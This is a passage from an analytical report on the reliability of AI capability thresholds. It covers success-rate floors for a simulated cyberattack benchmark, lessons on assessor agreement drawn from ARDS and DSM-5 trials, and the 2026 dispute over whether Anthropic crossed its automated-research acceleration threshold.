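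Anterola and colleagues describe what a working threshold would require but do not provide one. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage. A model would meet the threshold if it multiplied the overall chance of success by a preset factor, such as two, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. The drawback of a ratio is that doubling a 0.1% chance adds far less expected harm than doubling a 10% chance. A panel would therefore still need an estimate of the starting chance, which is one of the numbers nobody has.

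### A threshold at the first success

In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold, which they call a floor because companies could adopt stricter ones. A model reaches the floor if its success rate on the simulated 32-step corporate attack is "distinguishable from zero". The floor does not depend on the dollar calculation, and it does not establish whether success in a simulation predicts real crime.

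Testers must use the same test harness for every model, give each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and choose the number of attempts in advance. Without a fixed budget, a company could keep a model below the floor by stopping its attempts early.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
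| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues place the floor at the first success because no model had completed the attack before 2026. They also argue that a particular rate, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute than the difference between never and sometimes. They describe higher levels for finding software flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended targets, and say the current policy debate is about those levels.

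They use a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. A model reaches the floor if the lower end of its interval, calculated by the Clopper-Pearson method, is above zero.

This safeguard does not work. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten attempts, that rate is about 0.25%. It cannot be zero after a success, because a model with a true rate of zero would never succeed. The rule therefore requires only one success in n attempts, which a model could achieve by luck.

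If p is now the model's true success rate, the chance that it reaches the floor is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time reaches the floor in about 40% of evaluations, and one that succeeds 20% of the time reaches it in about 89%. Two laboratories that each gave the 5% model ten attempts would reach different verdicts 48% of the time.

The number of attempts also acts as a hidden cut-off. A model with a true success rate of 6.7% has an even chance of reaching the floor in ten attempts, but a rate of 1.4% gives the same chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of attempts but don't specify it, so a company could make the floor harder to reach by planning fewer.

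There is still a good argument for acting on one success. A model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by guessing, so a single success shows it has the ability, unless the testers made a scoring mistake or the solution had leaked. Attackers can also try again. If failed attempts took few resources and went unnoticed, an attacker using the model with a 5% success rate would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. A panel that accepts this argument could write "one success in 50 attempts" and leave out the confidence interval.

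A panel that wants to ignore very low success rates needs a floor above zero. It might require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would meet each floor.

| Lower end must exceed | Attempts | Successes needed | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 0% | 50 | 1 | 39% | 92% | Almost 100% |
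| 5% | 10 | 3 | Less than 1% | 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 50 | 7 | Less than 1% | 1% | 90% |

With the floor at zero, extra attempts make weak models more likely to reach the threshold, so a company that tests thoroughly is more likely to trigger its own safety obligations. Raising the floor to 5% means that extra attempts mainly help testers recognise the stronger models. Ten attempts are too few for a 5% floor, because they would miss a model with a 20% success rate about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.5, with two successes, would not have reached the threshold.

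Both versions require evidence that a model is dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm, a panel might instead require evidence that the model is safe, and add safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below 5%. Zero successes in ten attempts would not be enough, because the upper end would be about 31%. Even with no successes, it would take 72 attempts to bring the upper end below 5%.

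## Testing whether assessors agree

Two laboratories can reach different verdicts on a model because their test results differ by chance, or because they interpret the definition differently even when the results are the same. Medical researchers measure such disagreements by having several doctors assess the same cases independently.

They often report the result as kappa, which corrects the observed agreement (the share of cases on which two assessors agree) for chance:

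kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows two invented trials in which assessors A and B each judge whether 100 models cross a threshold.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "over" | 45 | 5 |
| Only A says "over" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "over" | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "below" | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
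| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** |

In the balanced set, each assessor puts half the models over the threshold. By chance they would both say "over" for 25% of models and both say "below" for another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each assessor puts 10% of models over the threshold. Chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

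Most AI models are far below a dangerous threshold, so a realistic trial would look more like the lopsided set. The 85 easy cases push raw agreement up to 90%. A regulator who heard only that figure would not know that the assessors agreed on only five of the 15 models that at least one of them put over the threshold.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the assessors. Suppose two assessors each judge 95% of models correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.81 if half the models truly crossed the threshold, but 0.45 if only one in 20 did. Kappas from different sets of cases are therefore hard to compare, so a trial should publish the full table of counts.

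### Reading chest radiographs

The panel behind the Berlin Definition of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) expected doctors to disagree about the shadows on a chest radiograph. It developed a reference set of images to improve agreement, according to *The Berlin definition of ARDS*.

In *Does training improve diagnostic accuracy and inter-rater agreement*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2017) tested whether the images helped. They asked 286 intensive care doctors in China to classify the panel's 12 radiographs as consistent with ARDS, inconsistent with it, or equivocal. The doctors then discussed all 12 images in a course of at least 90 minutes, and classified them again two months later. The table shows how often their answers matched the panel's.

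| Panel's verdict on the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with ARDS | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Equivocal | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| Inconsistent with ARDS | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| **All 12 images** | **42.0%** | **55.3%** |

Guessing would have matched the panel about a third of the time. After training, the average doctor still got more than five of the 12 wrong, and 80 of the 286 did worse than before. Agreement among the doctors hardly changed. Kappa went from 0.13 to 0.18, a difference that could be due to chance.

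The test was harder than ordinary practice in some ways. The doctors had no information about the patients, and the panel had chosen a third of the images because they were ambiguous. In an earlier study, which Peng and colleagues cite, 21 experts reading 28 randomly selected radiographs under the previous definition reached a kappa of 0.55. The readers and the images were different, so the comparison does not show that the Berlin wording reduced agreement. Still, it suggests that an AI panel may not be able to clarify a phrase such as "significantly help" just by attaching a few worked examples.

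*Interobserver Reliability of the Berlin ARDS Definition* (Sjoding et al., 2018) examined agreement on the whole diagnosis, of which radiographs are only one part, and found it moderate. Most of the disagreement came from how clinicians interpreted chest images. Even when one clinician diagnosed ARDS with high confidence, all the others agreed in only 72% of reviews.

Sjoding and colleagues recommend combining independent reviews by several clinicians. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviews, where r is the reliability of one:

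combined reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, averaging three reviews raises the reliability to 0.50. This calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Three AI teams that all relied on the same flawed benchmark would tend to make the same mistake, and averaging their verdicts would not remove it.

Another option is to give assessors better evidence. Hagens, Van der Ven and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of an interobserver agreement of ARDS diagnosis by adding additional imaging*, had three experts assess 401 patients on ventilators in two Dutch hospitals. The experts first said whether the image showed the shadows typical of ARDS, then rated their confidence in the overall diagnosis on an eight-step scale. Hagens and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which readers can interpret much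 like kappa.

| Evidence | Yes or no | Eight-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| First radiograph | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| CT scan | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Replacing a yes-or-no question with a confidence scale made almost no difference to agreement on the first radiograph, while adding a CT scan, which shows the lungs in cross-section, raised agreement by about 0.2. Lung ultrasound had a similar effect. The columns are not quite comparable, because the yes-or-no question was about the image and the scale was about the diagnosis. In 63% of the reviews where an expert had been unsure after the radiograph, the scan led to a moderately or highly confident rating. The ratings still left 152 of the 401 patients without a clear classification, so the three experts had to meet to decide. For AI, this suggests that a trial with real novices might settle more disagreements than a finer scoring scale.

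*Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography* (Caldonazzo, Herpe and colleagues, 2026) compared radiographs with CT scans in 277 patients at a French hospital who met all the non-imaging criteria for ARDS. Two radiologists read the CT scans together, and two intensive care doctors separately read the radiographs. The scans showed ARDS in 81% of patients.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|
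| Matched the scan | 75% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 78% |
| Specificity | 54% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Diagnosing ARDS in every patient would have matched the scan 81% of the time, more often than either of these two doctors did, but with a kappa of zero. The doctors' kappa with each other was 0.42, even though they read the same radiographs, so the radiographs' lower quality probably doesn't fully explain the doctors' poor match with the scans. They missed 7% and 10% of cases in which the disease had spread through the whole of both lungs, and 33% and 46% of those in which it affected only the lower parts.

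A panel can make a criterion stricter without making it more reliable. Caldonazzo and colleagues also tried a rule that counted only the denser shadows on the radiograph. False alarms fell, but the doctors now missed more than half of the true cases, and their agreement with the scan dropped to kappas of 0.15 and 0.17.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Psychiatrists rarely have a scan or a blood test to settle a diagnosis, so they rely on the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Before the fifth edition came out in 2013, the association tested draft criteria at 11 academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design, which involved 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients.

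Two clinicians, assigned at random, interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. The trial therefore also captured differences in what clinicians asked and what patients said. Having both clinicians watch one interview would have been easier, but they would have heard identical answers. The clinicians did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses and had only the training that any clinician could get after publication. They saw ordinary patients, many of whom had several disorders.

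Testing agreement on rare disorders would have required large random samples. For a disorder that affects 5% of patients, the organisers would have needed 28 people with the disorder to estimate kappa with a standard error below 0.1, which would have meant enrolling 560 patients at random. Instead, they sampled more heavily from patients likely to have each disorder, then weighted the results to match the clinic's usual mix.

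*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. The table lists six of the adult ones.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
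| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18 and 0.76 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 |
| Mixed anxiety and depression | About 0 | −0.04 and 0.19 |

A kappa of 0.28 for one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry is low. What it means for a patient depends on P, the share of patients who get the diagnosis. If one clinician has made the diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician will also make it is

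kappa + P × (1 − kappa)

At the Dallas site, kappa for depression was 0.27 and P was 37%. If the first clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, the second therefore had about a 54% chance of making the same diagnosis, compared with 27% if the first had not.

The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the result. Overlapping disorders probably explain part of it. One clinician might diagnose depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress. They would agree only on post-traumatic stress. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

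Differences between sites matter just as much for AI. When clinicians used the same criteria for bipolar disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Reliability depends on the assessors and the cases they see as well as on the wording of the definition. A definition that works well among the staff of one AI company could fail when auditors or government testers use it.

### Who decides how much agreement is enough

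In January 2012, before these results appeared, the organisers argued that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. A response in Psychiatric Times called this "a drastic lowering of the bar".

Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, made the same objection in more detail. Spitzer and Williams had run the field trials for the third edition in the 1970s, when they treated a kappa above 0.7 as good. Psychiatric researchers usually considered anything below 0.4 poor. The DSM-5 organisers had defended their lower bar by citing weak agreement elsewhere in medicine, including kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children. The letter pointed out that the researchers who studied those infections had themselves called that agreement poor.

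In their reply, the organisers said the older figures were probably too high. In the 1970s, clinicians had chosen which patients to include, and the organisers had trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. Only three diagnoses or diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas of 1.00 each came from three cases or fewer. The organisers also argued that a low kappa might be acceptable for a rare disorder, where a few random errors can outnumber the true cases.

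The report on the trials' results labelled kappas of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Frances (2012), in *DSM-5 Field Trials Discredit the American Psychiatric Association*, accused the organisers of changing the standard for acceptable agreement. Frances, who had chaired the task force for the fourth edition, said that earlier studies of depression had found agreement about twice as high under the same criteria, and blamed incompetence in running the trials. David Kupfer, who chaired the new task force, and Helena Kraemer, who designed its trials, replied in Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* that the earlier studies had used carefully screened patients and specially trained clinicians. They argued that ordinary patients and clinicians gave a truer picture.

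The organisers are more convincing than their critics on method, since a definition has to work for the people who will use it. Their case for the lower bar is weaker. The point about rare disorders does not excuse the kappa for depression, because between 19% and 37% of patients at the adult sites met the criteria. The timing also weakens their case, because they published the bar after the sites had finished collecting data in October 2011, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had already looked at the results.

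The association had also planned a second phase. According to Frances, it was meant for quality control, but the first phase ran 18 months late and the association cancelled the second to avoid delaying publication. *You Can’t Turn a Sow’s Ear Into a Silk Purse*, in Psychiatric Times, makes the same complaint, and both accounts come from critics. Kupfer and Kraemer reported that the three diagnoses with the lowest kappas had since been substantially revised or were no longer proposed, and that several others had changed too. The editorial accepted that the final criteria might need further testing after publication.

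### A reliability trial for AI thresholds

No exercise published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report kappa for a verdict on a capability threshold. Outsiders have occasionally applied a company's definition to a model. Anterola and colleagues, for example, judged that Anthropic's Mythos Preview met OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks. One verdict on one model cannot show how often assessors would agree. Disagreements become public one at a time, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Yet the companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" (quoted by Raman and colleagues). A panel could test that claim in two stages.

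In the first stage, every team would judge the same evidence files without conferring with the other teams. Each file would describe one model and contain its test scores, sample transcripts, the results of any trials with novices, and the test harness used for each result. Nobody could add to a file or ask the developer for more evidence. The teams should come from AI companies, government institutes, audit firms and universities, because the DSM-5 results varied so much from site to site.

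Most of the files would have to describe invented models. To reduce the standard error of kappa to 0.1, the target in the DSM-5 trials, a panel would need about 36 files if the verdicts resembled the balanced set at the start of this section, and more than 200 if they resembled the lopsided set. There are not 200 frontier models with full test records. With invented models, the panel can also put as many cases near the threshold as it likes and change one detail at a time. For example, two files might be identical except that 6% of novices succeed with the model's help in one and 12% in the other, which would show how large an effect each team considers significant.

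Invented files may be too tidy, though, and teams would then agree more than they would in practice. The panel should mix in files on real models with the names removed, and compare agreement on the two sets, although some assessors will recognise a real model from its scores. Files on biological weapons would also need to be edited or restricted to assessors with security clearance, since a transcript of a model giving dangerous help may contain dangerous information.

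Each team would give a verdict on every criterion before an overall one. Suppose the teams' kappa for Anthropic's non-novel weapons threshold is 0.35 overall, 0.80 on whether the people in a trial had "basic technical backgrounds" and 0.20 on whether the model "significantly" helped them. The panel would then know to define "significantly". Without the separate figures, it might rewrite the whole sentence without fixing the main problem. Small disagreements also add up. If two teams agree on each of five criteria 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all five only 59% of the time.

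In the second stage, the teams would test real models themselves, much as the DSM-5 clinicians each conducted their own interview. Every team would test each model three ways:

- with its own test harness
- with a common harness and a fixed computing budget
- with the common harness again, in fresh runs

If verdicts differ under the teams' own harnesses but match under the common one, the definition should specify a harness, as the Berlin Definition specifies a minimum ventilator pressure. If one team's verdict changes between its two runs with the common harness, the result depends heavily on chance and the definition should require more attempts. This stage is expensive, so it might cover only five or six models. Kappa would be very imprecise with so few models, so the panel would do better to publish every verdict.

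Before seeing any results, the panel should also decide how much agreement it needs. A regulator may find it easier to choose this minimum by considering the chance that a second team would confirm the first team's verdict. The table assumes that teams judge 10% of models to be over the threshold.

| Kappa | Second team says "over" if the first said "over" | Second team says "over" if the first said "below" |
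|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 2% |

The DSM-5 organisers called a kappa of 0.4 good. At that level of agreement, a company that disliked one team's verdict could hire a second team and have a better than even chance of a different verdict. Requiring a kappa of 0.8 would make this much less tempting, but only three of the 12 site results in the DSM-5 table above came within 0.05 of that figure.

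If agreement stays low, the panel can still use the results to set a threshold. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the teams nearly always agree on models that score below 40 or above 60 on a test, but split on those in between. The panel could set the cut-off at 40, so that a developer has to add safeguards whenever competent assessors might disagree.

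High agreement would not prove that the cut-off is in the right place. For example, every team could agree that a model had passed a multiple-choice test that has little to do with carrying out an attack. Once the panel has rewritten a criterion, the old kappa no longer applies, so the panel would need to test the new wording on files the teams have not seen and leave time for this before its publication date.

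## The dispute over Anthropic's automated research threshold

In 2026, several assessors applied Anthropic's written threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to Anthropic itself and reached different verdicts. One case is not enough to calculate a kappa, but the assessors published enough of their reasoning to show why they disagreed.

If AI helps to build better AI, the dangers behind Anthropic's other thresholds could develop very quickly. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives two ways to cross the threshold:

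- **Substitution:** its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration:** the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The dispute is about acceleration. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report covering it if redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

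### Twice the progress, ten times the work

The policy defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, so overall growth is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not achieve this. If computing power still grows threefold, efficiency must improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of gains at the old pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the pace of discovery takes more than three times the labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) of METR uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. The pace then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times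 the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that about a tenfold increase in labour would be needed by late 2026.

A company could therefore become much more productive and remain below its threshold. Kwa (2026), also writing for METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code was equally good, this implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with this conclusion. Even if it is right, a doubling of output is well below the increase Cotra's model requires.

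### How the wording changed

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it separated automating entry-level research from dramatically accelerating progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold on 2 April, in version 3.1. The company called that version's changes "mostly clarificatory", but acknowledged that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive and were made to match its underlying intent.

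Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, settled a question raised in discussion about whether AI tools would cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, since ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might just continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

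The new wording requires progress to be twice as fast as both of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The second is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

### The verdicts

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold's latest wording was a week old at the end of that period. The report's public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

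METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public conclusion matched its best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold.

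In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed by 15 July.

The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a later estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks on internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

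The main published evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and have gained 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Park (2026) notes in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* that METR did not design this assessment around the policy's threshold.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, ahead of a planned share sale. According to Cotra, the company said in its registration document that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

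| Published in 2026 | Assessor | Period judged | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | To 15 July | Research without AI | Less than double |
| Early November | Anthropic, share filing | Near future | Policy's threshold | May imminently meet it |
| 5 November | METR, review | To 15 July | Policy's threshold | Plausibly crossed |
| 5 November | METR, assessment | October | March 2024 to October 2025 | About double; no ruling on the threshold |
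| 6 November | Cotra | October | Fastest earlier sustained rate | Apparently crossed |

The five opinions are not independent, because Anthropic supplied the data for all of them and Cotra relied on colleagues' published findings. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the company's models improved between July and October.

### Unequal evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report, so an outsider who disagreed with Cotra could not tell whether the hidden evidence would settle the matter.

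Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it had other potential conflicts of interest. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

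### Which baseline?

The assessors used different parts of the definition. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's description of the report in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A result below two on that comparison is enough for a verdict of "not crossed", but for a verdict of "crossed" the policy also requires a comparison with past progress.

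METR's figure of 1.9 compares current progress with past progress. The other half of the test compares it with how fast Anthropic would now be moving without AI, which nobody can observe. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, the models would have gained about 18 points a year without AI. The actual 29 points would then be only 1.6 times that rate, and Anthropic would be below its threshold.

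That calculation depends on a guess and on a literal reading of the policy. The policy also says that automation need only plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may contribute. But under the literal reading, any other cause of faster progress raises the expected rate and makes doubling it harder. Cotra summarises the test as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with cause as a separate question. Under that reading, METR's figures come much closer to meeting the threshold.

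The past rate is disputed too. In November 2026, a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Its acceleration might therefore be the same one-off gain from better training, a year later.

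This objection is serious because a change of method can evidently have an effect of this size. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original version of the index, found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

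METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so the public evidence cannot rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

Lupus assessors also have to judge causes, but they can at least test the patient for an infection. Someone assessing Anthropic's threshold cannot run the company for a year without AI for comparison.

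### A model or a trend

The first way to meet the threshold depends on what Anthropic's models can do. The second depends on how fast capabilities are improving, which is a property of a series of models and of the people and computers that produce them. But the policy uses the threshold to decide whether an individual model is "highly capable".

Suppose a new model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers, but the company's progress has doubled over the previous year. Someone assessing the model could conclude that it had not crossed the threshold, while someone assessing the company could conclude that the threshold had been crossed, even if both agreed on every fact. The policy does not specify whether the label would then apply to the newest model, to every model that contributed to the doubling, or to all later ones.

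The threshold also does not specify whose progress counts. Its phrase "the pace of AI progress" could mean Anthropic's pace or the whole industry's, and the two could differ considerably if a competitor made a breakthrough that Anthropic had not matched.

### Observation and expectation

Because the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling, it can cross the threshold before the doubling happens. This makes sense for a warning, but the policy sets neither a time limit nor a level of confidence. An assessor who expects progress to double within three months and one who expects it within three years could both say that the company has crossed the threshold.

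The phrase "may imminently meet" is ambiguous because "may" can mean either likely or merely possible. If Anthropic's staff thought progress was likely to reach twice the baseline soon, and the other conditions held, they already had the expectation that the policy describes, but not if they thought it was merely possible.

### A cut-off inside the margin of error

Even with an agreed baseline, the cut-off of 2 would lie inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is treated as a rough probability range, there is about a 40% chance that the true acceleration was at least 2. The 1.97 that METR calculated for July is below the cut-off by less than half a point a year, on an index that normally rises 15 points a year.

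The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty was distributed across benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An informal analysis in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) allowed for a one-off jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and still found that progress afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier rate.

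More data will help only if the tests continue to measure progress. METR's estimate already relies on increasingly saturated benchmarks, on which the best models score close to the maximum. The estimate also covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and success on those may not carry over to choosing which experiment to run next.

### Evidence that arrives late

METR calls this an early warning threshold, but a change in the rate of progress is visible only after several models have been built. Speeding up from 15 to 29 points a year adds about 1.2 extra points a month. In dprkay's analysis, pairs of model versions that appeared to share the same underlying model differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The choice of which version to score could therefore hide about six weeks of doubled progress.

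Outsiders learn even later, because companies use models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how the estimate rose over the autumn of 2026. It was at least 1.5 in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the document for a Haiku model, and 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. A reader who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed.

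Publishing the assessment also takes time. METR's verdict on the situation as of 15 July appeared 113 days later. If the rate of progress had already doubled by 15 July, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in more than seven months.

Tests of individual models have not provided an earlier signal. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" but expressed less confidence in it.

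Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey for its February report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse. It also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared after the report. It objected that Anthropic's argument left out substantial acceleration before full automation, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

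One candidate is growth in researchers' productivity. Park reports that METR cares more about whether this growth has sped up than about how productive researchers are now, because sustained acceleration generally requires faster-growing inputs. But productivity is hard to measure. In an informal October poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, and METR treated this as very loose evidence. On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

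### What better drafting could fix

Anthropic could clarify the threshold without new evidence. It could remove the disagreement over past progress by naming the index, the baseline period and the companies whose models count. It could also state whether a doubling caused partly by other factors is enough. To separate models from trends, it could apply the acceleration test to the company and list which models become "highly capable" if the company meets it. For expected progress, it could require a specific probability, such as a 50% chance of doubling within six months.

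A definition can specify what to do when the estimate is uncertain, though no wording can make the estimate precise. The table applies four possible rules to METR's comparison with past progress, leaving aside the policy's other conditions.

| Rule | METR's figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | Not crossed |
| Best estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | Not crossed |
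| Upper end of the interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Crossed |
| Best estimate is at least 1.5 | 1.9 | Crossed |

The third rule guards best against misses, but poor data widen the interval, so a company could be counted as crossing the threshold because it measured badly. That would at least give the company a reason to measure better. The fourth rule would give earlier warning, and Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter obligations, may be sensible.

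Rewording the threshold cannot establish how fast research would have gone without AI, or give outsiders the redacted evidence. The policy could, however, guarantee reviewers the right to publish their estimate, its uncertainty interval, and whether they think the threshold has been met. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment about what caused any speedup, but they would know exactly which question the reviewers had answered.

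## Checking medical definitions against patient outcomes

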